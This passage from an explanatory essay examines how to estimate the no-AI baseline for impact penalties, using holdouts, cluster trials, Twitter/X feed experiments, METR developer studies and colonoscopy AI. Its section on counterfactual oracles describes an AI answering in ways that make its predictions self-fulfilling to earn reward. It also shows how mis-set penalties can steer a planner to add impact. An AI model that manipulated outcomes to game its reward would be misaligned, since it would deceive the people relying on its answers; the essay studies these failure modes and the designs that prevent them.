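Their worked example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure in pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk but has slight risks of its own, so doctors want to give it only to the women most likely to benefit. With 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new version of the score every five years, N is about 400,000. In simulated data resembling the original patients, the best holdout size is 10,271 women by one method and 13,313 by another, or roughly 3% of the total. The expected number of cases over five years is almost the same for both, at 8,172 and 8,164. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring towards a larger holdout, because outcomes can worsen sharply when it is too small.

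These sizes are for retraining the score, and measuring its impact may take more women. The paper's figures imply that about 2.0% of women with a score develop the condition. For women without a score, the paper gives 2.35% in one place and 2.2% in another, so the score's impact is only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. With a holdout of 10,271 women, the estimated rate without a score would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.3 points. That is too imprecise to show reliably whether the score has any effect, and halving the margin would take four times as many women.

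Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues say that studying women who had a score but received no treatment isn't an adequate substitute for withholding the score. For example, suppose a group of women have identical records, but half have a family history of the condition that the records omit. Without aspirin, the risk is 8% for women with a family history and 2% for the rest. The group's score is moderately high, so doctors ask about family history and give aspirin to every woman who has one. The untreated women then have a rate of 2%, although the whole group's average risk without aspirin is 5%.

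The baseline differs from both figures because doctors without the score would still treat some women. If they gave aspirin to half of those with a family history, cutting their risk to about 5%, the overall rate would be about 4.3%. We can measure that rate only among women whose doctors had no score. For the same reason, drivers who ignore the planner's advice can't replace a holdout group. They have seen the advice, and they may have ignored it because they know the streets unusually well.

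### Is it fair to withhold a useful system?

Women in the holdout lose the benefit of the score, so a few more of them will become ill. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that the alternatives are worse, because without a holdout the score becomes less accurate for everybody, whereas a holdout confines the harm to a small group. They add that this argument fails where it would be unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score, and that holdouts are easier to justify for less serious conditions, such as tooth decay.

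This reply is about total harm, so it doesn't justify exposing a woman in the holdout to a risk for women who will be pregnant in five years. It also depends on using the holdout to improve the score. If a company only wants to calculate an impact penalty, it has to show that a better estimate of side effects is worth what people in the holdout lose. That seems easy for a route planner, where they lose a few minutes in traffic, and much harder for a medical system that saves lives.

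People may also refuse to go without an AI. *Impact of AI Tools on Learning Outcomes* (Benedek and Sziklai, 2025) describes an experiment at Corvinus University of Budapest that barred a random half of a class from using AI in lessons and exams. The researchers raised the marks of the lower-scoring group so that both groups had the same average. The university's Ethics Board and Student Council had approved the plan, but students complained to the media and eventually to a state secretary in the Hungarian government, and the researchers had to merge the two groups for the final exam. Nearly all the students already relied on AI. A holdout chosen before a launch may meet less resistance because it doesn't take away something people already use.

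### An oracle that learns from hidden answers

A proposal from AI alignment applies the same idea to single answers. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI that can do nothing except answer questions. Its answers can still change events, and if designers reward it for accuracy, it has an incentive to give answers that make themselves come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle to remove this incentive. With a small probability, a random event E, called an erasure, hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system later compares the hidden answer with what happened. The reward is

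R = I_E · S(F, o),

where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and I_E is 1 if an erasure occurred and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, a measure of accuracy with the highest expected value when o equals the expected value of F. An example is −(F − o)². If people do read the answer, the oracle earns nothing, so it gains nothing by influencing them. Its best answer is E(F | E), the expected value of F when nobody reads the answer.

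Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When a prediction was published, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would have made 6, a published prediction of 6 led to a profit of 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The network learned only from cases where its prediction was erased, and its error in those cases fell to zero. In published cases the error remained, because the network was predicting what profits would be without its predictions.

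An impact penalty has to be calculated from that error. The baseline for this company is 6, and publishing the prediction added 1.8. If the network had been trained on published cases instead, it could have settled on the performatively stable prediction of 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5), and its records would not have shown the baseline.

The erased cases show what happens when nobody reads one particular answer but the effects of all earlier answers remain. For the lane, hiding the planner's output from the whole city on a random day would give the count with the planner switched off (820) rather than the count if it had never been deployed (700).

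Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle might account for this and predict what happens when people read the second oracle's answer. The quantity of interest is E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value of F when both answers are hidden.

Later work separates the safety benefit of this design from its value as a source of data. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the oracle with a diagram that contains both the actual world and one where nobody reads the answer. The reward depends only on the second world, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the first. In a variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the AI's planning model. People then always get their answers, but nobody observes what they would have done without them, so the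 accuracy of the baseline depends on the accuracy of the model.

### When the AI affects the holdout

The main weakness of a holdout is that its members live among people who have the AI. A spillover is an effect of one person's use of the AI on people who do not use it. Suppose the chance that a driver uses the lane on a given day is:

- 0.9% for drivers with the planner;
- 0.8% for holdout drivers, who have never had it but live among people who do;
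- 0.7% for drivers in a city where nobody has ever had it.

Holdout drivers see a steady stream of cars turning into the lane, and some of them follow. (The earlier figure of 0.5% was for drivers who delete the planner after two years of learning from its travel times that the main road now moves well.)

In a city of 100,000 drivers, comparing users with the holdout gives an impact of (0.9% − 0.8%) × 100,000 = 100 cars a day. The true figure is 200, because

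0.9 − 0.7 = (0.9 − 0.8) + (0.8 − 0.7).

The first bracket is the direct effect of having the planner, and the second is the spillover. A holdout measures only the direct effect. A larger holdout would narrow the margin of error around 100 but would not move the estimate towards 200, unless it were large enough to change traffic across the whole city.

Spillovers can also make the estimate too high. If the planner sent its users down the main road and caused a jam that pushed holdout drivers into the lane, an analyst comparing the two groups would conclude that the planner had cleared the lane, when it had only changed who was driving there. The analyst therefore can't treat a holdout estimate as a lower limit without knowing how the spillover works.

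### Randomising whole towns

One remedy is a cluster design, in which a lottery decides which towns get the planner, rather than which people. No one in the other towns has it, so drivers there use their lanes 0.7% of the time, and comparing the two groups of towns gives the full impact. The towns must be far enough apart that traffic in one doesn't affect another. The result is an average over many towns, and the effect on a particular lane may differ from it.

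A varying-share design adds a second lottery. The first decides what share of each town's drivers will get the planner, and the second decides which drivers they are. This lets the analyst measure direct effects and spillovers separately. It can also help estimate the never-deployed baseline when every town has some users. Suppose drivers without the planner use the lane 0.725% of the time in towns where a quarter of drivers have it, 0.75% where half do, and 0.775% where three-quarters do. A straight line through these figures gives a baseline of 0.7% at a share of zero. The analyst has to assume that the line stays straight below a quarter, so it is safer to include some towns without any users.

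Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, used this design to study intensive job counselling that private agencies gave to unemployed graduates in France. The researchers suspected that people with a counsellor might take jobs that other applicants would have got. They sorted 235 local labour markets into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, a lottery assigned the areas to offer counselling to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible job seekers. A second lottery picked which job seekers in each area would be offered it.

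The main results are for people who were out of work at the start, eight months after the offer:

| Comparison | Difference in the share with a long-term job |
|---|---|
| People offered counselling, compared with others in the same areas | +2.5 points |
| Those others, compared with people in areas without the programme | −2.1 points |
| People offered counselling, compared with people in areas without the programme | +0.4 points |

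An ordinary experiment would have produced only the first row and made the programme look like a success. The last row follows from the other two and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the apparent benefit came from harm to the comparison group. By twelve months, the gains over others in the same areas had disappeared as well.

The evidence for displacement is only suggestive. The estimate of −2.1 points is significant only at the 10% level, and the effect appeared among men but not women, which Crépon and colleagues had not expected. They also couldn't show that displacement grew with the share of people offered counselling, partly because eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers on average. Raising the share of eligible graduates with an offer from 25% to 75% therefore raised the share of all young job seekers with an offer by only 9.5 percentage points.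 Displacement was larger in places with few jobs, as theory predicts. According to J-PAL, the research network that summarised the study, people without an offer in the most competitive job markets were 7.7 points less likely to have work than people in areas without the programme.

Spillovers were hard to measure precisely even with the experiment's 235 areas, and an AI company would rarely have that many separate places to work with. Its users may also have friends and colleagues in every region. Counselling had almost no effect on the average graduate's chance of a job, but it may have changed who got the jobs. An impact penalty based on total employment would miss any such change.

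### Twitter's chronological control group

Twitter ran one of the longest holdouts on record. When it introduced a personalised home feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on the old feed, which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which had almost two million daily active accounts, with a sample of other users. The holdout users had never had a personalised feed, so their own past use of one could not affect the results.

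The researchers found that people in Britain with the personalised feed were 112% more likely to see posts from Labour and 176% more likely to see posts from the Conservatives. In six of the seven countries studied, the feed boosted the largest mainstream party on the right more than its counterpart on the left, though the boost for individual politicians was not significantly linked to their party. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues later found a similar advantage for right-leaning accounts in feeds collected after Twitter's change of ownership.

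The algorithm still affected the control group through other people. If it showed a speech to a user who then shared it, that user's followers in the control group could see it in their chronological feeds. Suppose that 10% of people would see a party's posts if nobody had a personalised feed. With the algorithm in use, 22% of people with personalised feeds see them, and sharing raises the figure in the control group to 11%. The experiment would measure a boost of 100%, but the boost over a Twitter without the algorithm would be 120%. Huszár and colleagues expect their figures to be too low for this reason, and do not present them as unbiased estimates of the algorithm's effect.

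Other spillovers could be harder to trace. Politicians may have learned to write posts that the algorithm favours, and the control group would see those posts too. The algorithm also changed over the years, partly because Twitter used differences between the two groups to improve it. The holdout therefore shows only the effect of the version running at the time, compared with a chronological feed.

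### When the holdout finds another AI

A person in a holdout can look for similar help elsewhere. Heckman, Hohmann and colleagues (2000), in *Substitution and Dropout Bias in Social Experiments*, studied this problem in an experiment on classroom job training, where some people who were refused a place had good alternatives. Comparing the two groups then measures the programme against those alternatives. If the groups do equally well, the programme may be useless or just as good as what the control group found. Crépon and colleagues had the same problem late in their experiment, when members of the control group began to enter another counselling programme, and left those later participants out of the analysis.

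Suppose 60% of the planner's holdout install a rival planner with the same effect. Their use of the lane rises to 0.9%, so the average for the holdout is

0.6 × 0.9% + 0.4 × 0.8% = 0.86%,

and the estimated impact falls from 100 cars to 40. An analyst who knows how many drivers installed the rival can correct for this as with an instrumental variable, dividing by the 40-point difference in planner use: 40/0.4 = 100. This restores the direct effect, assuming that the two planners are equally good, but it leaves out the spillover as before.

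General-purpose AI makes substitution very easy. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed contrasted AI studies with drug trials, where the control group probably couldn't get the drug. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that control groups in online studies are likely to use AI because the tools are free, and recommends checking that they did not.

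Recent trials that checked for AI use in their no-AI groups have found some. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) estimates that 13% of its no-AI group used AI. There was direct evidence for 6%, and another 7% left the task page and then added text in bursts as large as those of people using the study's assistant. AI use differed between the groups by about 70 percentage points instead of 100. If AI helps with the task, the comparison understates the effect of using it, and dividing the estimated effect by 0.7 would make it about 1.4 times as large. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), a trial with software developers, one person in the no-AI group reported using AI. Compliance may be lower still when a trial asks existing users to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), it was 81% among those who finished.

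Researchers deal with the problem in several ways, some of which create new errors. *Echoes of AI* moved the developer who had used AI into the AI group, so that person's assignment was no longer random. Some experts told Paskov and colleagues that they remove participants who break the rules. If those who turn to AI are the ones who find the task hardest, removing them makes the no-AI group look more capable than it was. Other experts suggested lending participants laptops with restricted access, or offering an amnesty after the study so that people would admit to using AI. Benedek and Sziklai put their no-AI students in an offline computer lab, which prevented cheating but also took away the rest of the internet, so the comparison was no longer only about AI.

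Short experiments can use such controls, but a company can't supervise its holdout for years. Randomising whole towns doesn't solve the problem either, because drivers in a town without the planner can install a rival's. As other AI systems spread, a holdout increasingly shows how people act with another company's AI rather than without any. That may be the right comparison if the designer has decided to include the rival in the baseline, but it doesn't reveal the 700 cars that would use the lane if no planner existed.

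## Does taking the AI away restore earlier behaviour?

A company that never set up a holdout can still switch its AI off and see what people do. This simple experiment only shows how people act after the AI is removed. People who have used an AI for years may not return to their earlier behaviour.

### When a habit outlives the advice

Suppose the company switches the route planner off for a week. On the first day, the lane carries 820 cars, as in the earlier examples, because some drivers who know the short cut stay on the main road while they wait for the planner to come back. By the end of the week, those drivers are taking the lane from memory, and the count is 850. The company subtracts this from 900 and concludes that the planner adds 50 cars a day, when the true figure is 200.

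The missing 150 cars belong to drivers who learned the short cut from the planner and no longer need its advice. If a share s of this habit survives each further month without the planner, then

count after m months = 700 + 150sᵐ.

If s is 1, the count stays at 850 and the estimated impact at 50, however long the planner is off. If s is 0.9, the count falls to 742 after a year, and the estimated impact is 158. Forgetting is much faster in the traffic equation used earlier, which also gives 820 cars on the first day but 706 by the seventh, so a one-day test wouldn't be enough to distinguish these cases.

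An analyst who trusts the formula can try to calculate where the decline will end. With s at 0.9, the first three monthly counts are 850, 835 and 821.5. The drops are 15 and 13.5, so each is 90% of the one before, and all the drops will total 15/(1 − 0.9) = 150. Subtracting that from 850 gives the correct baseline of 700. But a third count of 822.5 would give 760, and one of 820.5 would give 400. Traffic counts vary by far more than one car, and ordinary growth would also affect them during the months of waiting.

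### Switching X's algorithm on and off

One way to test whether an AI's influence lasts after its removal is to compare the effect of introducing the AI with the effect of removing it. If nothing lasts, the two effects are equal and opposite. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in one experiment. In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between a chronological feed of accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, the default, which also showed posts from other accounts. At the start, 76% of the participants were using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. A lottery then assigned each person to one feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

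| Feed before → feed during the study | Republican policy priorities | Called investigations of Trump unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment | Followed a conservative account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological → chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| Chronological → algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% | 11.7% |
| Algorithmic → algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% | 9.8% |
| Algorithmic → chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% | 10.0% |

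The people who used the chronological feed throughout gave the least conservative answers. Everyone else had used the algorithm during the study or just before it, and their political answers were similar whichever feed they ended up with. An analyst with only the bottom two rows would conclude that the algorithm had no effect on political attitudes.

Switching the algorithm on moved people's policy priorities in a conservative direction by 0.11 standard deviations (95% interval 0.02 to 0.20). It moved an index of all the questions about policy and current news by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off moved the index by 0.02, also in a conservative direction, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A small sample doesn't explain the lack of a detectable effect, because 3,759 people started on the algorithmic feed, compared with 1,206 on the chronological one.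 The published p-value implies an interval of about −0.03 to 0.06 for switching off, which excludes a full reversal of −0.12. Neither switch had a detectable effect on party loyalty or on hostility between supporters of different parties.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm shows users posts from political activists, and some users then follow those activists. Among the 2,387 participants whose follow lists the researchers collected, switching the algorithm on increased following of conservative activists by 0.18 standard deviations. Switching it off had no significant effect on whom people followed, so the activists' posts kept appearing in the chronological feed.

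A browser extension provided more direct evidence by recording the posts in each person's chronological feed. Some people who started on that feed switched to the algorithm for seven weeks. Afterwards, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feed was 9.0 percentage points higher (interval 2.6 to 15.5) than for people who never switched. Once someone has used the algorithm, their chronological feed is therefore a poor stand-in for a world without it, because the feed draws on a list of accounts that the algorithm helped to build. The estimate is rough because only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and if about a quarter of them started on the chronological feed, it depends on roughly 150 people.

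The result may also explain an earlier finding from Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 US election, Guess and others moved users of both platforms from an algorithmic to a chronological feed. The change altered the political content people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on attitudes on X either, so the Meta result is compatible with a lasting effect from people's first exposure. However, Meta's algorithms may never have shifted attitudes at all. The Meta experiment only switched the algorithm off, so finding out would require one that switched it on.

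Experiments in which people leave a platform offer some further support. One found that people who left Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarised. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that leaving has political effects because, unlike changing the feed, it also cuts people off from the accounts they follow.

### Were the two groups different from the start?

The study assigned feeds at random, but people had chosen their own feeds before it began. Those who started on the chronological feed were slightly older (51.6 against 50.1), more likely to have a college education (63% against 56%) and more likely to use X for serious news. They may also have been easier to influence. If so, the algorithm could have shifted their views during the study without ever having shifted anyone else's, and the results would not be evidence of a lasting effect.

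The researchers reweighted the participants so that each starting group had the other's mix of age, education and similar characteristics, and the results held. They also used these characteristics to predict which feed each person would have started on. If people who tend to pick the chronological feed respond more strongly, the effect should vary with this prediction. It did not vary significantly with the prediction, but it did vary with the feed people had actually used. Both checks rely on recorded characteristics, and the researchers accept that an unrecorded trait, such as a desire for control, could affect both the choice of feed and the response to it.

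The group that stayed on the chronological feed also differs from people who never had the algorithm. The algorithmic feed was the default, so many of them had probably used it before they changed the setting. Any lasting effect of that use is already in their answers, so the measured effect of switching the algorithm on may understate the difference from a world in which X never had it.

A stronger design would randomly assign people who had never had the AI to two groups. One group would continue without it, and the other would use it for a time and then lose it. Any later difference between the groups would be the trace left by the AI. Twitter could have run something close to this with the 1% of users it kept off the personalised feed from 2016. It could have switched the feed off for a random sample of its other users and compared them with the 1%, which would have measured the trace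 without self-selection.

People who had to change feeds dropped out slightly more often than people who didn't (22.7% against 20.9%), which is another possible source of error. The researchers dealt with this using Lee bounds, which assume here that having to change feeds made some people leave the study but never made anyone stay who would otherwise have left. Under that assumption, the group that kept its feed includes a few people who would have left if the lottery had assigned them to switch. They make up (79.1 − 77.3)/79.1, or 2.3%, of those who remained in that group.

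Nobody knows which people they are, so the analyst tries both extremes. In the group that stayed on the chronological feed, 19.6% called the investigations of Trump unacceptable. Removing 2.3% of the group lowers that figure to 17.7% if everyone removed gave this answer, and raises it to 20.1% if none of them did. The estimated effect of switching the algorithm on is then between 5.1 and 7.5 percentage points, before allowing for sampling error, compared with 5.6 in the table. This is a rough calculation that uses the overall dropout rates, but Gauthier and colleagues also conclude from their own bounds that dropout does not explain their results.

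### Do people know how they would manage without AI?

The participants on X accepted $2.50 to use their assigned feed and return for the second survey. Taking AI away from people who use it for work is harder. Asking them what they would have done without it would be much cheaper, but a trial with programmers gives reason to distrust such answers.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran the trial for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because they listed the tasks beforehand, AI could not inflate the results by splitting one job into several small ones. The measure was

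average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden − 1,

so a negative number means that AI saved time.

Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025 (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. For a task that took an hour with AI, the measured effect implies about 50 minutes without it, while the developers' belief implies 75. They had worked both with and without AI within the same few months and were still wrong about the direction of the effect. A driver who has used a planner for two years has less evidence to judge from when asked how often they would have taken the lane without it.

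The wording of the question also matters. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for extra jobs that they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth the time, such as making an interactive chart of their data. But even two questions about value that were meant to be equivalent got noticeably different answers. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

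### Programmers who would not go back

AI tools soon improved, and METR began a second trial in August 2025. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they consider its results unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to take part, because random assignment would make them do half of their tasks without AI.

METR (2026) covers 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, the estimated change in task time with AI was −18%, with an interval of −38% to +9%. For the 47 new developers, it was −4%, with an interval of −15% to +9%. Both estimates suggest that AI was now saving time, but both intervals include zero.

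Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. This figure doesn't show how many tasks were missing. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has two such tasks and eight others that take two hours either way. All ten would take 20 hours with AI and 56 without, a saving of 64%. If the developer submits only the eight, the trial will show no saving. That result is correct for the submitted tasks but is a poor guide to the developer's work as a whole. METR therefore regards its estimates as a likely lower bound on how much time AI saves these developers.

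The 64% is also a flawed measure of impact. Without AI, the developer might never have spent 40 hours on those two tasks. In that case, AI saved no time on them, and its effect was two extra pieces of finished work. Timing tasks cannot show which work people would have chosen to do without AI.

The developers' reluctance to work without AI may partly reflect lower pay, and not only AI having become much more useful. METR had cut the rate from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made slow work by hand less attractive. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR believes that higher expectations of AI were the main cause, but the pay cut probably contributed. Offering developers randomly assigned rates would help to separate the two effects.

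### What bounds could recover

Lee bounds can correct for only the part of this selection that occurs after random assignment, such as when developers failed to finish tasks that the coin toss had assigned to be done without AI. One developer finished none of those tasks.

Suppose the coin toss puts 100 tasks in each group. Developers finish all 100 with AI, in an average of 2 hours, but only 80 without it, in an average of 2.2 hours. The simple comparison gives a saving of 9%. If anyone who would finish a task without AI would also finish it with AI, the analyst can remove 20 tasks from the AI group to make the groups comparable:

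- If the 20 quickest tasks averaged half an hour, the other 80 averaged 2.375 hours, so AI made the work 8% slower.
- If the 20 slowest averaged five hours, the other 80 averaged 1.25 hours, so AI saved 43%.

The identified range therefore runs from an 8% loss to a 43% saving for tasks that developers would finish with or without AI. It is wide because a fifth of the tasks without AI are missing. The bounds for X were much narrower because the dropout rates there were almost equal.

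Tasks that developers never submitted are a different problem, because they are missing from both groups and the trial has no record of them. Analysts would need extra information to put bounds on the time AI saves across all tasks. If the developer with ten tasks had logged the two withheld ones and estimated that they would take 40 hours by hand, an analyst could assume that they would take between 0 and 40 hours with AI. All ten tasks would then take between 16 and 56 hours with AI, a saving of between 0% and 71%. This range still depends on the developer's estimate. Analysts would have even less information about developers who refuse to take part at all.

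METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, which should leave fewer gaps in the data. It also considered making each developer use AI for all their tasks or for none. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join. Such trials are also likely to become more expensive. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR gives this figure little weight because the question was hypothetical, and suggests asking again with a real chance that respondents lose access for a month.

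### Comparing AI with older AI

METR's more recent studies have no group working without AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. They each used one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants can't hold tasks back because everyone gets the same one, and presumably few people object to working with a slightly older model.

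But the baseline is now Opus 4.6. For a comparison with no AI, an analyst would have to multiply the 1.8 by the effect of Opus 4.6 relative to no AI, which this experiment did not measure. The 2025 trial did compare AI with no AI, but it used older models and different tasks, so combining the two results would give an unreliable figure.

Other recent estimates use the past as the baseline. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up research at the company. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. That attribution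 is an attempt to estimate what the current pace would be without AI, which cannot be determined from the earlier pace alone.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts instead from a report that Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, a standard economic model gives

increase in research output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

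The figure depends on a line of code being worth as much as before. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code for a task when they could use AI (interval 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing by 1.8 cuts the eightfold increase to about 4.4, and the same formula then gives 2.1. Kwa still thinks the true figure is probably above 2, but some METR colleagues disagree. Epoch AI, a research group, uses AI models to estimate how long software work would have taken an engineer without AI, and describes these estimates as noisy. All these methods rely on a model or a judgement rather than direct observation of people working without AI.

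### When people lose a skill

The drivers on the lane kept a skill the planner had taught them, which made the planner's impact look too small. People can also lose a skill they no longer practise. Taking the AI away then leaves them worse off than if they had never had it, and comparing them with current users makes the AI look more helpful than it is.

The drop in unaided detection of adenomas that Sánchez reviewed may be a case where taking the AI away did not restore earlier behaviour. Budzyń and others (2025) found the drop at four centres in Poland between September 2021 and March 2022, according to Reiss in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*. The centres began using AI to detect polyps late in 2021. Detection fell by six percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5 according to HMP Global Learning Network.

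Suppose doctors using the AI now find adenomas in 26% of examinations. That is 3.6 points above their current unaided rate of 22.4%, but 2.4 points below the 28.4% rate before the AI was introduced. If the rate would have stayed at 28.4% without the AI, then the AI has lowered detection by 2.4 points, and a company that estimated the AI's impact by switching it off would wrongly conclude that it had raised detection. The study cannot confirm that the rate would have stayed the same, because it had no group of doctors who never used AI.

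The study also did not test what happens after the AI is gone because, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. In their own study in Norway, the six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the AI and 27.2% after the researchers removed it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. A small lasting loss is also possible, since the odds ratio for the Norwegian doctors was 0.93, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish odds ratio was 0.69, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.89. The intervals overlap, although the studies counted different growths.

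Random assignment provides clearer evidence that AI can affect what people learn. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 developers in which AI assistance lowered scores on a comprehension test, except among developers who asked the AI for explanations instead of handing the work over to it. After the AI is removed, people could therefore be less able to work alone or no worse off, depending on how they had used it.

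## How should an impact penalty use an uncertain baseline?

The lane's baseline was 680 cars a day when estimated from the comparison town and 800 when estimated from the holdout. If a designer accepts that the baseline could be anywhere between these figures, then with 900 cars a day on the lane, the measured impact is between 100 and 220. Any error in the baseline causes an error of the same size in the measured impact, which is then multiplied by the penalty's weight.

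### When a wrong baseline changes behaviour

Suppose the planner earns 0.75 points of task reward for each car it adds to the lane, because those drivers save time, and loses one point for each car of measured impact. With the true baseline of 700, adding 200 cars earns 150 points and loses 200, so the best policy is to leave the lane alone. With a baseline of 800, adding 200 cars earns 150 points and loses only 100. Leaving the lane at 700 earns nothing and loses 100, because 700 is 100 cars below the supposed baseline, so the penalty pushes the planner to add traffic.

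*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline partly because an agent that does nothing then gets no penalty. If a penalty instead compares an observed count with an estimated one, an error in the estimate can cause an agent to be penalized for doing nothing.

The error can also change whether an action appears to raise or lower impact. Suppose traffic on the lane has already fallen to 800 cars, and new routes would reduce it to 750. The measured impact falls from 120 to 70 if the baseline is 680, but rises from 0 to 50 if the baseline is 800. In general, reducing the count from y₁ to y₂ lowers the measured impact only if the baseline is below the midpoint, (y₁ + y₂)/2, which is 775 here. A drop from 900 to 750 has a midpoint of 825, which is above the whole range of baselines, so this larger change lowers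 the measured impact whichever baseline is right.

A designer could avoid penalising reductions by counting only added cars. Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, similarly ignores states that become easier to reach. But if the baseline is set at 800 when the true figure is 700, the planner can add 100 cars without penalty.

### One number, an average or a range

The designer needs a penalty rule that uses the range of 680 to 800. The table compares four rules under the same rewards. The last column shows the number of cars that maximizes the planner's total reward.

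| Rule | Penalty at 900 cars | Penalty at 700 cars | Best count for the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| True baseline, 700 | 200 | 0 | 700 |
| One number, 740 | 160 | 40 | 740 |
| Average over the range | 160 | 43 | 785 |
| Largest impact in the range | 220 | 100 | 740 |
| Smallest impact in the range | 100 | 0 | 800 |

A designer who uses one number treats it as correct. The planner then aims for 740 cars, and its reward doesn't account for the chance that 740 is wrong.

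An average requires a probability for each possible baseline. The table gives every value from 680 to 800 the same weight, so for a count y inside the range the expected impact is

E|y − b| = [(y − 680)² + (800 − y)²] / 240.

Outside the range, averaging gives the same penalty as using the single figure of 740. An identified range comes with no probabilities, so the designer has to supply them. Weighting 680 at 80% and 800 at 20%, for example, would give an impact of 196 at 900 cars instead of 160.

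The last two rules use only the ends of the range. Penalizing the largest possible impact means giving up some benefits that may have been harmless. Naiff and Goel make the general point that overstating impact constrains an agent more than necessary. Penalizing the smallest possible impact means accepting any change that counts as no impact under at least one possible baseline. The largest-impact rule does not always discourage action, because it also penalizes an idle planner by 100 points, and the planner can reduce that penalty by adding cars.

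Another option is to keep the whole range and allow a change only if it doesn't increase the measured impact under any baseline in it. This rule would allow a drop from 900 to 750. But once the count is inside the range, the rule blocks every change, because the present count is one of the possible baselines and any change would move away from it. A planner that stopped at 800 on the way down would have to stay there. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues find a similar problem with a rule they call unambiguous desirability. It accepts a policy only if the policy scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person might come to have. Inaction always meets this standard, and in some of their examples it is the only policy that does.

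A designer who keeps the range could have the system ask a person when the possible baselines disagree. Lindner and colleagues suggest something close to this, treating a high penalty as a request for the designer's feedback. The person can decide which risk to accept but is in no better position than the system to know the baseline.

Averaging can also hide a disagreement about how to define the baseline. In 2022 work on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues give equal weight to scores based on current, initial and natural preferences, calling this "hedging our bets". Those scores would differ even if the designer knew all three sets of preferences exactly. For the lane, giving equal weight to the starting-state baseline of 600 cars and the never-deployed baseline of 700 produces an average impact of 50 at every count from 600 to 700. The planner would then receive the same penalty whether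 it left the lane at 700 cars or kept 100 of those cars off it.

### Updating the baseline from current logs

A fixed estimate of the baseline goes out of date because people also change for reasons unrelated to the AI. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) lists practice, fatigue, forgetting, feedback and exposure to other resources among these reasons. A company might therefore keep re-estimating the baseline from new data. But if the data come from the planner's own logs, each new estimate also includes some of the planner's effect on people.

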